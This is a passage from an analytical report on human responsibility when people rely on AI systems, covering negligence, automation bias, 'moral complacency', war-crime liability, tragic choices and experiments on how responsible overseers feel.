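Several philosophers have tried to stop the regress sooner. Some argue that people can be blameworthy if they know they are running a risk, even if they don't know they are doing wrong. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless hold that a person can be to blame for forgetting something if they knew that what they were doing made forgetting more likely. On this view, an officer who recognised herself in a training session on relying too much on scores could be blameworthy even though she never decided to stop reading files. William FitzPatrick argues that ignorance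 is culpable when it results from vices such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity, if the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Neil Levy objects that people with these vices do not see them as vices, so from their own point of view they have no reason to change.

George Sher goes further in *Who Knew?* (2009) and denies that blame requires awareness at all. In his best-known example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but she gets caught up in a dispute about a punishment, forgets the dog for hours and comes back to find it unconscious. She had no ill will towards the dog, and leaving it briefly was not wrong, so her blame cannot be traced to an earlier fault. Most people would still blame her. Sher argues that she is to blame because she could and should have remembered, and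 because her forgetting came from traits that make her the person she is, such as her concern for her children. Critics reply that this connects the lapse to her psychology without showing anything bad about her attitude to the dog.

Greenberg makes a similar objection to two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz. Hart thought it fair to punish negligence if the person had the normal capacities to do what the law requires and a fair opportunity to use them. Raz, in *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011), relies on what he calls a domain of secure competence, the range of things a person can do easily. If a driver forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car in front, he is responsible because his ability to respond to reasons has misfired within that domain. A driver with dementia is not responsible, because remembering would take him a superhuman effort. Mason (2023),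 in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, follows Raz in treating this responsibility as direct, meaning that it does not derive from an earlier choice the driver controlled.

Greenberg accepts that capacity matters but argues that it cannot explain why a lapse reflects badly on someone. For that, Greenberg says, the lapse must also show ill will or too little good will. Greenberg's argument is not about AI, but it implies that moral complacency could be what makes some carelessness blameworthy. An officer who overlooks a bank statement because the phone rang may care a great deal about the applicant. If she overlooks it because she no longer thinks of refusals as something she does to people, the lapse shows a lack of concern.

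People can also have something to answer for when nobody was negligent, as in the case of the careful lorry driver. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. Experts in ageing and physical therapy helped to develop the robots, which are suitable for the job. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. Porter argues that responsibility goes back to the people who took part in the decision to delegate the task, including those who designed, approved and used the robot. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk, but the harm is attributable to them in any case.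 If Porter is right, a manager who took every precaution and then told Tom's family that the matter was between them and the robot would be abdicating a responsibility without having been negligent.

### Neglect and deference

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) make the most detailed attempt to separate carelessness from other ways of relying on a machine. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, they argue that weak automation bias, in which a person never checks the contrary evidence, is a form of negligence. The person does not mean any harm but ought to have known better, given their role and the evidence within reach. In strong automation bias, the person has seen that evidence, and they call this different failing epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of whose judgment it is.

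Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as within reach only if a person with the expertise suited to the role could, with their best mental effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine. Evidence that exists somewhere in the system but would take unreasonable effort to find does not count. They therefore exclude errors that result from an impossible workload. They also exclude people who follow a system because their institution punishes dissent, such as a physician who fears a reputation for overprescribing. That physician doesn't trust the machine too much, though she could still come to treat its decisions as no concern of hers.

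An obvious objection is that deference can be rational. If a person is unsure of her own judgment and knows that the system has a good record, it seems sensible for her to follow it, in which case she isn't biased. Strong automation bias would then be limited to people who are confident that the machine is wrong and follow it anyway, and a sceptic may doubt that such people exist.

Jovchevski and colleagues have two replies. The first is that a person's self-confidence affects how much they trust a system but not how much trust the system deserves, so someone who lacks confidence can still overtrust it. The second is an example in which a loan officer is assessing a small-business owner whose income varies for legitimate reasons. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy but rates his confidence at only 2 out of 4. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows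 that the system's data includes too few gig workers, but he defers to it because it has generally been accurate. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they say, we can fairly call it biased, even though he trusted the system more than himself.

The example is more convincing than the argument about overtrust. Whether it is reasonable to defer depends on how the system compares with the person using it, and a person's self-confidence is some evidence, though unreliable, of how good their judgment is. It may be reasonable for a trainee, but not an expert, to defer to a system that is right four times out of five. The loan officer's mistake is easier to identify, because he had a specific reason to think the system was weak on applicants like this one and answered it with a fact about applicants in general. His reasoning was poor regardless of how the loan turned out. But the example only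 covers people who know about a relevant weakness. An officer who had never heard about the gap in the data might have deferred reasonably.

Jovchevski and colleagues think that deference can be wrong beyond the errors it causes, because it can compromise a person's autonomy. They give several arguments for this, of varying strength. In one of their examples, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has a long history of smoking, both well-known warning signs. He judges that it is probably not benign but discharges the patient without follow-up. He is acting against his own belief, so in an important sense he is not governing himself. They acknowledge that this argument applies only to someone who is confident in his own assessment.

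A less confident radiologist may still lack autonomy if his trust never responds to evidence. One error by a generally reliable system is no reason to stop trusting it. But if he repeatedly replaces his correct judgments with the system's incorrect ones and still trusts it as much as before, he may not be using his ability to revise his beliefs. It is unclear how many errors would be enough to show this.

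Their broadest argument is about how people see themselves. On some accounts, a person acts autonomously only if she regards herself as entitled to make the decision. Workplaces can weaken this attitude. If an officer must write a long justification whenever she disagrees with the score, and none when she agrees, the score becomes the standard against which she has to defend her judgment. She also gets less practice in judging cases on her own. This resembles moral complacency, since in both cases she has stopped thinking of the decision as hers. However, she may have stopped because she feels unqualified to make it, rather than because she feels she doesn't have to answer for it.

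Jovchevski and colleagues come closest to Kaas's concern with an argument about duty. They start from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many critics hold that letting a machine decide whom to kill fails to respect human dignity. Armies keep a person involved partly so that somebody exercises moral judgment, so that person must be able to justify the decision with reasons specific to the case. They consider the system's past accuracy a reason to trust the system, but not a sufficient justification when someone's life or basic interests are at stake. The person may still follow the system's recommendation, but only after reflecting critically enough to keep what they call "deliberative ownership" of the decision.

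They even say that an error by a human who defers to a machine is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine explicitly authorized to act alone. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because someone who defers too often may still stop some of the machine's mistakes. But they are right on the more modest point that if an institution employs a person to exercise judgment and the person does not exercise it, having a human there gives false assurance.

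Deliberative ownership is nearly the opposite of moral complacency. A loan officer, for example, might say afterwards, "I saw the income records, I trusted the score and I was wrong." He failed to exercise the judgment his job required, but he has not disowned the decision and would be the right person to apologise for it.

### Comparing negligence and moral complacency

The definitions of negligence and the distinction between neglect and deference come from published work. The comparison with moral complacency is this report's reconstruction, and it assumes that the state Kaas describes is an attitude that shows in conduct. The abstract of Kaas's paper does not make this comparison, and Jovchevski and colleagues do not use the term "moral complacency".

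Negligence is a failure of conduct, so a court does not need to know how an officer regards her job to establish that she should have read the bank statements. Moral complacency is a stance towards the decision. Two officers could miss the same ten files for the same length of time, and one could be mortified when she found out while the other saw no reason to be questioned about it.

One lapse is enough for negligence, even though Alessandra may have looked after the dog perfectly for years. Moral complacency is a stance, which normally lasts, so it would be odd to call someone morally complacent because of one bad afternoon. Negligence can also last a long time, though, as when a clinic never asks any patient about allergies.

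Moral complacency, unlike civil negligence, doesn't require harm, since people can disown good decisions as well as bad ones. A loan officer could disown her decisions for ten years while the system made no serious mistakes. Nobody would have grounds to sue, and the bank's records of bad loans wouldn't reveal her attitude.

A negligent person is unaware of a risk that she should have noticed. Someone who is aware of the risk and carries on is reckless. A morally complacent officer may know the risk very well. She might be able to quote the system's error rate and still regard it as somebody else's problem, but she may not notice her own attitude, particularly if it developed slowly.

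The natural remedy for negligence is more care, and a checklist, a second reader or an extra ten minutes per file may prevent the next mistake. These measures could leave moral complacency unchanged, because an officer can complete a checklist and then treat the result as the checklist's decision. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two design tools for countering strong automation bias when there is enough time: reflection machines, which prompt users to think critically about a recommendation, and defeaters, which warn them that an output may be unreliable. Both are meant to reduce excessive trust, and they too could leave moral complacency unchanged. Taking responsibility also doesn't make someone careful, since people who feel answerable for everything still forget things.

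Each failing can nevertheless lead to the other. Coco (2023) notes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that feeling the machine is responsible for a choice contributes to automation bias. An officer who has disowned the decisions has less reason to open the files. Negligence may also lead to moral complacency. Williams (2019) argues in *Taking Responsibility for Negligence and Non-negligence* that we have a fundamental responsibility to gain control over our own agency and over a risky world. If so, an officer who makes no effort to notice how her work habits are changing may be negligent about her own attitude, and may become morally complacent as a result.

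### One loan decision

Suppose a courier applies for a loan to buy a van. The bank's scoring system marks him as high-risk. His bank statements show that his income is irregular but has covered his bills for two years. The bank's rules allow the loan officer to overrule the score, and a reasonable officer would read the statements but could then decide either way. The officer refuses the loan. Another bank lends him the money a few months later, but by then he has lost a valuable contract. He repays the loan on time.

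The table shows four ways an officer could have reached the same refusal. It is an illustration created for this report, not a published classification. "Negligent" here means morally rather than legally negligent, because a court might doubt that a lender owes applicants a duty of care, or that reading the statements would have changed the outcome.

| | Officer treats the decision as her own | Officer treats the decision as the system's |
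|---|---|---|
| Officer takes due care | She reads the statements, judges the income too uncertain and gives the courier her reasons. She is neither negligent nor complacent. | She reads the statements and checks the data behind the score, then tells the courier that the score decided. She is complacent but not negligent. |
| Officer does not take due care | She forgets to open the statements. When the courier complains, she says that she made a mistake and reopens the case. She is negligent but not complacent. | She leaves the statements unopened because she thinks that deciding is the system's job, and tells the courier to complain to the software company. She is both negligent and complacent. |

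The careless officer who admits her mistake has failed the courier, perhaps more seriously than the careful one who disowns the decision. Negligence is a different fault from moral complacency, not a lesser one. The careless officer was trying to decide the case herself and did it badly. But her admission has to mean something. If she forgets the statements again next week and apologises again, her apologies begin to look like a routine for getting rid of complaints.

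The careful officer who says that the score decided is the harder case. One might object that she must be negligent, because nobody can take due care over a decision without making it. Whether she is negligent depends on what due care includes. She has confirmed that the figures are right, that the file is complete and that the system is suitable for couriers, so she has done what a reasonable officer would do about the risk to the courier. But she sees these checks as making sure that the system can decide properly, and when the courier asks why she refused him, she has no answer of her own. If a bank's standard of care also requires officers to reach an independent judgment, she falls short of it, and fewer people will be complacent without also being negligent.

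The officer's statement that "the score decided" does not prove she is morally complacent either. If the bank forbade officers to overrule the score, her statement would be fair, and the courier should take his complaint to whoever made that rule. If she had weighed the case herself and blamed the score to avoid an argument, she would be making a dishonest excuse. She is morally complacent only if the decision was hers and she sincerely does not see it as hers.

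Two questions are not enough to describe other officers. A reckless officer knows that the score is unreliable for couriers, realises that she may be about to turn down a good applicant, and rejects him without reading his application because it is late on Friday. She has taken a risk knowingly rather than failed to notice it. She could still accept responsibility for the decision ("I took a chance") or put it on the system, so recklessness is compatible with either attitude. The loan officer whom Jovchevski and colleagues describe would be close to reckless if he was thinking of the gap in the data when he deferred to the system, and closer to negligent if his trust in the system had made him forget it.

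A wilfully blind officer suspects that the statements contradict the score and doesn't open them, so that she can later say she didn't know. She is hardly complacent, although she too avoids answering for the refusal. She protects herself because she expects people to hold her responsible, whereas a morally complacent officer sees nothing to protect herself from.

An overworked officer has two hundred applications a day and about two minutes for each. She doesn't have time to read the statements, so she follows the score. On Hart's view, she lacks a fair opportunity to use her abilities, and Jovchevski and colleagues would not call her error automation bias. It would be wrong to infer moral complacency from her conduct, even though it may look identical to that of the officer who thinks the system decides. If she complained to her manager every week about the workload, that would be good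 evidence that she still regards the decisions as hers. The manager who set the target of two hundred has more to explain. He may have been negligent if he never considered how it would affect applicants, and he may be morally complacent as well if he thinks the system takes care of those effects.

### War crimes and the operator's state of mind

International criminal law is a demanding test of these distinctions, because a conviction depends on exactly what the defendant knew and intended. Coco considers whether someone who trusts a weapon system too much can be guilty of a war crime. Coco uses "complacency" to mean automation complacency, not the state that Kaas describes.

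The main example is a drone that patrols a war zone and misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle. In one version, the operator approves the drone's request to fire. In the other, the drone begins the attack and the operator could stop it but does not. In both versions, the operator should have recognised the mistake but trusted the machine.

The Statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. To be guilty of attacking civilians, the operator must have known that there were civilians in the targeted area and must have meant to attack them. Someone who believed that the car was a military vehicle has made what lawyers call a mistake of fact. The belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may suspect a defendant of lying if the belief was absurd.

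The doctrine of wilful blindness might close part of this gap. Coco discusses a proposal that the court treat operators as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. No judgment of the court had adopted this reading when Coco wrote. Even if one did, prosecutors might still be unable to show that the operator intended to attack civilians.

The Statute also prohibits attacks that the perpetrator knows will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. For this crime, the operator must actually have judged that the harm would be excessive. Coco thinks that an operator affected by automation bias or complacency will probably not have made that judgment. Moral complacency could therefore protect an operator from conviction. If she never weighed the civilian deaths because she wrongly believed that was the machine's job, she lacks the state of mind that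 the crime requires.

Some courts have accepted less than full intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard could cover an operator who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and approved the strike anyway. But people who trust a machine too much may not perceive any risk, and so would not be reckless in the usual sense. Coco concludes that operators who approve or fail to correct a machine's error are criminally responsible only where the law punishes negligence, or a form of recklessness that doesn't require awareness of the risk.

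Coco does not separate weak from strong automation bias, but the distinction could matter in court. An operator who never looked at the video feed can say she had no idea anything was wrong. One who saw children near the car and fired because the system classed it as military has a weaker excuse, since what she saw may have made her aware of the risk. She might still escape conviction if she honestly believed, because of the system's classification, that there was no risk. On Jovchevski and colleagues' account, her deference would still be a serious moral failure.

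Prosecutors could charge commanders instead. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) advocate applying command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders can be liable for crimes by their forces, when armies use AI to select targets. Coco had doubted that this would work. On the orthodox view, human subordinates must have committed the crimes, so an error by the machine itself does not count. And if the operators lacked the required state of mind, it is doubtful that they committed a crime for which their commander could be liable.

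Coco suggests that legislators consider new offences for people who use autonomous weapons, based on negligence or on strict liability, which requires no fault. Sentences would be lower than for intentional crimes, and the hope is that operators would take more care. A negligence offence would fit the officer who forgets to open the file better than the one who reads it and says that the score decided. An operator who checked the target thoroughly would not be guilty of negligence, even if she regarded the killing as entirely the machine's decision. Coco also mentions a proposal to require operators to explain in full why they approved a machine's choice of target or decided not to veto it. This would affect her more directly, because she would have to give reasons of her own.

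## When relying on a machine's judgment is acceptable

A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic after a blood test relies on a laboratory and its machines, and nobody would accuse her of abdicating her responsibility. If she repeated every test herself, she would see fewer patients and probably make more mistakes. Leaving part of a decision to a machine therefore does not by itself make someone morally complacent. It also matters why she leaves it to the machine and what she still regards as her job afterwards.

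### When deferring is rational

Suppose a system gets 95 of every 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right and a doctor working alone gets 85 right. They disagree about 14 patients, and the system is right about 12 of them. If the doctor always follows the system, she gets 95 right. She can do better only if she can tell which two of the 14 it is wrong about, and each time she overrules it on one of the other 12, she turns a correct diagnosis into an error. If the system got 99 right, she could correct at most one of its diagnoses, and there would be at least 14 that she could make wrong by overruling it.

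In many experiments, people working with an AI have introduced more errors than they corrected. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was stronger, and adding the AI raised it by 0.46 where the person was stronger. Most of the experiments used older, simpler systems and their results varied enormously, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic today.

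*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* gives a medical example. Intussusception is a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next and can block it. Three radiologists looked for it on abdominal X-rays, with and without AI software.

| | Children with the condition correctly identified | Children without the condition correctly cleared |
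|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists using the software | 47.6% | 93.0% |

The software helped the radiologists avoid false alarms, but it did not help them find more sick children. On average, they must have disregarded a correct result for at least a third of the children who had the condition.

Whether the radiologists made things worse depends on how common the condition is and how bad each kind of error is. If 100 of every 1,000 children have it, the software alone finds about 82 of them and raises about 165 false alarms. Radiologists using the software find about 48 and raise 63 false alarms. They avoid three false alarms for each extra child they miss, which is worse overall if a false alarm means an ultrasound scan and a miss means a dangerous delay. If only 10 in 1,000 have it, they avoid about 33 false alarms for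 each extra miss, and it is less clear whether the software alone is better. The figures come from three radiologists reading old X-rays, so they may not match what happens in an emergency department.

Treatment plans are harder to score because they contain many separate decisions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a test from cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. In a randomized study in April 2026, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. An automated grader compared the plans with the experts' ratings.

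Physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but many AI systems did even better on their own. The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. With all of those recommendations added, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians had evidently included useful things that GPT-5.4 had left out, so the result is a reason for physicians to give its recommendations more weight, but not for hospitals to do without physicians. The grading may also have underrated the physicians, because it often counted a step as missing if a plan only implied it, and physicians may not write down routine advice and follow-up.

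The best AI system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases and the worst system's in 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a doctor will not notice if she assumes the system's plan is complete.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. That is a good reason to give doctors the software, but comparing doctors with and without AI does not show whose judgment to follow when a doctor disagrees with it.

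The case for deferring to AI systems gets stronger as they improve. Margondai and colleagues mention a test of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65% and the best model 39% in late 2023. Within about a year, models had overtaken the experts. But this progress does not affect Smith's claim that computers reckon without moral commitment, because his claim is not about accuracy. If a system misdiagnoses only one child in 10,000, doctors have an excellent reason to follow it, but it can't take responsibility for the harm to that child.

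### Danaher on tragic choices

Accuracy can justify leaving a diagnosis to a machine, because a diagnosis is right or wrong. Some moral decisions have no right answer, and John Danaher thinks these provide a different reason to use machines. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* draws on Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who thinks he got married on a Friday, and then learns it was a Saturday, drops the mistaken belief. But someone who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, may still regret missing New York. Similarly, a doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other.

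Danaher argues that values such as freedom and equality do not seem to fit on a single scale, and that no person can replace another. The doctor can therefore have something to regret even after saving the patient with more years of healthy life ahead, as a critic might recommend. Even if Danaher is wrong, most people are unsure how to make such comparisons, and their uncertainty is enough to leave them with a burden.

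Danaher describes three ways of coping with moral conflict. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which spares them distress and lets them carry on but requires them to avoid the truth. They can delegate the choice, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field, but then somebody else may suffer. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. Or they can make the choice themselves, which develops their moral character but exposes them to guilt and to unfair blame from people who would have chosen differently.

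Delegating a decision to a machine has fewer drawbacks than delegating it to a person, because machines do not suffer. But people benefit only if they accept that neither they nor the machine is responsible. Danaher mainly means forward-looking responsibility, the duty to make the choice, so people must be able to say that the choice was not theirs to make. Kaas would call that abdication if the choice was still theirs, so Danaher needs to show that people can properly give up this duty.

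Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to think are reliable and take account of the competing values. He adds that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions, and that before delegating they should discuss openly whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of agency.

Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, suggested that accepting a responsibility gap might be worthwhile in content moderation to spare human moderators, if machines did the job equally well. But a company could spare its moderators without creating a gap, by having software screen the images and still answering for what it allows and removes. Crootof found the paper thought-provoking but still expected to argue for closing such gaps.

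The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for the outcome. If a hospital's managers divided money between treatments for different illnesses themselves, they would be responsible for the result. Di Nucci sees no reason why they should be less responsible if they chose to have a machine do it.

Danaher answers that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they could not be blameless for making it themselves. The farmers do not have to answer for where the arbitrator draws the line, but they can ask the arbitrator to explain it. When managers give a choice to a machine, nobody takes over the arbitrator's duty to give reasons, so the comparison works better for delegating to people. Danaher also argues that nobody should have to bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice. If so, we could stop blaming doctors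 for such choices, whether or not they used a machine. Danaher suggests that machines could help to break the habit of blaming them, but does not test this. Even someone who deserves no blame can owe the family an explanation.

Danaher sometimes favours opaque systems, because a system that explains its trade-offs forces people to face them again. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that people be confident in how the system handles those trade-offs. The managers could test the system on sample cases, but they would have to decide which results were acceptable, which would involve many of the same tragic choices.

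A company could also abuse the argument by calling an ordinary decision tragic. Danaher discusses "agency laundering", in which people obscure their responsibility by passing a decision through something else. Facebook, for example, denied responsibility for facilitating antisemitic advertising and appealed to the complexity of its algorithm. As safeguards, Danaher proposes open discussion beforehand and insurance funds that compensate victims without holding an individual liable. Money would help a family whose mother did not get the ventilator, but they would still not know why she was denied it.

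### Susienka on moral weight

Danaher wants to spare doctors a burden, but Susienka says in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that patients have a right to expect their doctors to carry it. Susienka is concerned with grave decisions in relationships that already involve duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. Susienka argues that people would lose something if an AI system made these decisions, even if it always reached the same conclusions as human experts.

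Defendants sentenced by an AI system would lose what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. A defendant who faces life in prison should have a judge who understands what the sentence will mean for him, endorses it as her own decision and tells him so. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. On this view, an AI system can't bear that weight because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out the system's sentence doesn't bear it either.

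Susienka thinks that the judge also loses a reason to ask whether a harsh law is just, because she no longer has to apply it herself to the person in front of her. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka argues that democracy depends on citizens who feel responsible for their society, and that they may lose this feeling if machines make more of their decisions.

One supporting argument is weak. Susienka objects that AI judges people by statistics, and that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". But a patient has a good reason to have an operation if it works for 90% of people like him, and human experts learn from earlier cases too. A fairer objection is that a system may ignore something important about this patient, though better data might fix that.

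Assuming that the machine and the experts agree also makes Susienka's argument easier to defend, because a human decision is then just as accurate. If radiologists would miss 34 more of every 100 sick children than the software would, parents might reasonably prefer the software, however much respect the radiologists would show. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts may prefer an AI judge. The public should debate and decide where people have a right to a human decision. Susienka identifies a real loss but does not show that it always outweighs the benefits of using AI.

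A doctor who relies on a machine's diagnosis may still avoid much of this loss if she thinks about what the diagnosis means for the child and explains it to the parents in person. Susienka doubts that having a human sign off is enough, since people with the power to overrule a system seldom use it. But a judge with fifty cases a day may not bear the moral weight even of a sentence she worked out herself. People who face grave decisions need someone with the time to pay attention to them, and keeping machines out of the courtroom would not guarantee that.

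### Responsibility without blame

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) doubts that machines threaten anything valuable in responsibility. Gogoshin argues that blame and praise are mainly meant to make people behave well and repair the harm they do, but often achieve neither. People who fear blame hide their mistakes, and many who take the blame cannot repair the damage. If so, we lose less than we think when a machine causes harm and nobody deserves blame for it.

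Gogoshin takes an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to fire workers who made mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid faults and Toyota sold bad cars. The company later began treating mistakes as information about the manufacturing process and became known for quality. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. These are only before-and-after comparisons, and Toyota also started listening to its workers' advice, so the effect of removing blame is uncertain.

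Toyota's new method worked only if workers reported the faults they saw. A worker who thought faults were the machine's responsibility would have had no reason to report them. So while Gogoshin's argument may make gaps in blame less worrying, moral complacency would do at least as much damage in a workplace without blame as in one with it.

Gogoshin recommends replacing blame with what Waller calls "take-charge responsibility", the kind a captain has for a ship, and wants groups to exercise it before they put a system into use. Everyone with a legitimate stake in the system should know what it does and how often it fails, and should agree that it is needed and serves the public. They could then tolerate its mistakes and deal with the consequences together. Gogoshin does not specify who has a legitimate stake or what counts as needed. A familiar problem with shared responsibility is that each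 member of the group may assume somebody else is watching the system.

### Answering for the decision to delegate

Danaher, Susienka and Gogoshin disagree about what people owe each other once a machine has made a decision, but none of them thinks that people should delegate decisions to a machine without careful thought. Someone can therefore delegate a decision and still be accountable for doing so. Wood (2024) similarly argues that at least one person will almost always be responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows.

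Suppose a hospital lets the intussusception software decide which children get an ultrasound at night. The clinical director who approves this needs evidence that the software works with the hospital's own X-ray machines and on children like its patients. She also has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more sick child. If she keeps the manufacturer's setting without asking what it is, the manufacturer has made that choice for her.

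Someone then has to compare the software's results with what happened to the children, and have the authority to switch it off. The hospital also needs people who could do the work without it. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After the doctors began to use AI routinely, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study covered only 19 doctors, and differences between the patients before and after could explain the drop. Still, a hospital could cheaply guard against the risk of lost skill by having its radiologists read some X-rays unaided.

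Parents should know that software made the decision and whom they can ask to review it. If the software misses a sick child, the director should explain to the parents why the hospital relied on it, what error rate she accepted and what she will change, not just tell them that the software got it wrong. She owes them this explanation even if she chose carefully and so may have nothing to be ashamed of.

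The doctor on duty did not set up this arrangement, and she is responsible only for what it leaves to her, such as noticing that a child is getting worse after the software has cleared him. She also can't change the arrangement on her own. A radiologist asked to give an independent second reading, for example, should not copy the software's answer. If she thinks the software is better at the job than she is, she should tell the director and let the director decide whether to stop asking for a second reading.

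## Experiments on how responsible people feel

The way a hospital divides work between its software and the doctor on duty may also affect how responsible she feels. Khomkhunsorn, for example, expects people to stop seeing a reliable system's results as their own. Researchers have begun to test claims like this by giving volunteers a task, adding a real or simulated AI, and asking them how responsible they feel.

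### Six possible actions or one

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had people oversee a simulated delivery drone and analysed the answers of 274 of them. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of flights in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm signalled that they should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The person had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

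A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left people six, four, two or one action to choose from. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to judge. People then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

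People with one action felt less responsible than people in any other group, and the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The effect was large; a standard conversion of the test result implies that the number of actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers. Those with one action also saw a weaker link between their own conduct and the crash, and felt that they understood it less.

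Accuracy in the first nine flights changed at the same point. People with one action did better than everyone else, but those with two did no better than those with six. This may be because the AI removed the worst actions first, and most people would have avoided those anyway.

Companies and lawmakers put a person in charge of an automated system partly to prevent accidents and partly so that somebody is responsible. These aims conflicted in this experiment, because the AI's restrictions made the flights safer only when they left people only one option, and those people felt less responsible. The overseers also could not take credit for the extra safety, since anyone who clicked the only available button got the right answer. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in such cases.

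The dilemma is less severe when rejecting the recommendation is a real option. In the experiment, rejecting every action could not save the drone, and people offered only one action rejected it in just 22 of 700 decisions. But if a loan officer rejects a system's single recommendation to refuse a courier a loan, he may get the loan. The result for people offered one action therefore does not apply to every system that makes one recommendation.

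Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening felt responsibility, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. A choice is meaningful if it can change the outcome and the person has enough information to use it well. But in the tenth flight every action failed, so the people with several actions had no meaningful choice. They still felt more responsible for the crash, not knowing that they could not have prevented it. A company could exploit this by adding a useless second button, which might make an overseer feel responsible for accidents she could not prevent. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which would make her the kind of scapegoat that Elish describes.

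It is less clear whether people with one action blamed the AI instead. According to the abstract, judgments of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section includes a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. If the difference is real, it is small, accounting for about 4% of the variation by the same conversion. Judgments of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. So people do not seem to have shifted most of the responsibility they disclaimed to the AI or its developer.

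### Advice that leaves the options open

Many AI systems only give advice. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who played drone pilots deciding whether to attack. Some decisions were easy. In others, an attack would kill enemy fighters but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk.

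Every participant made decisions with and without an AI's recommendation, which appeared after they had studied the scenario. They had 15 seconds for some decisions and 4 seconds for others. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they rated how responsible they felt for it, from −100 ("not at all") to 100 ("fully").

The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. Having only 4 seconds lowered the rating by a further 2.4 points. The fall with the AI is more interesting than the one in the drone study because the AI didn't remove any of the participants' options and they were comparing the two situations from their own experience. But it is also much smaller, at six points, or 3% of the scale, and officers who rate themselves at 69 out of 100 still feel largely responsible for their decisions.

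*Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar experiment in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers again felt less responsible when they had the AI, especially under time pressure. However, they seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when the AI made a mistake, so the effect may be weaker when a person most needs to step in.

### An AI teammate or a human one

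Salatino and colleagues compared having help from an AI with having no help. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI teammate with a human one and found what looks like the opposite result. Its four online studies had about 1,800 participants in total. In most of them, participants imagined working at a bank in a team of two that approved loans. An audit then found that the team had, for example, discriminated against some applicants. Nothing in the story suggested which of the two was at fault, and participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between themselves and their teammate.

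| | Own share with an AI teammate | Own share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (discrimination) | 47.8% | 40.8% |
| Study 3 (loans too large to repay) | 58.9% | 48.5% |
| Study 4 (discrimination) | 55.6% | 45.3% |

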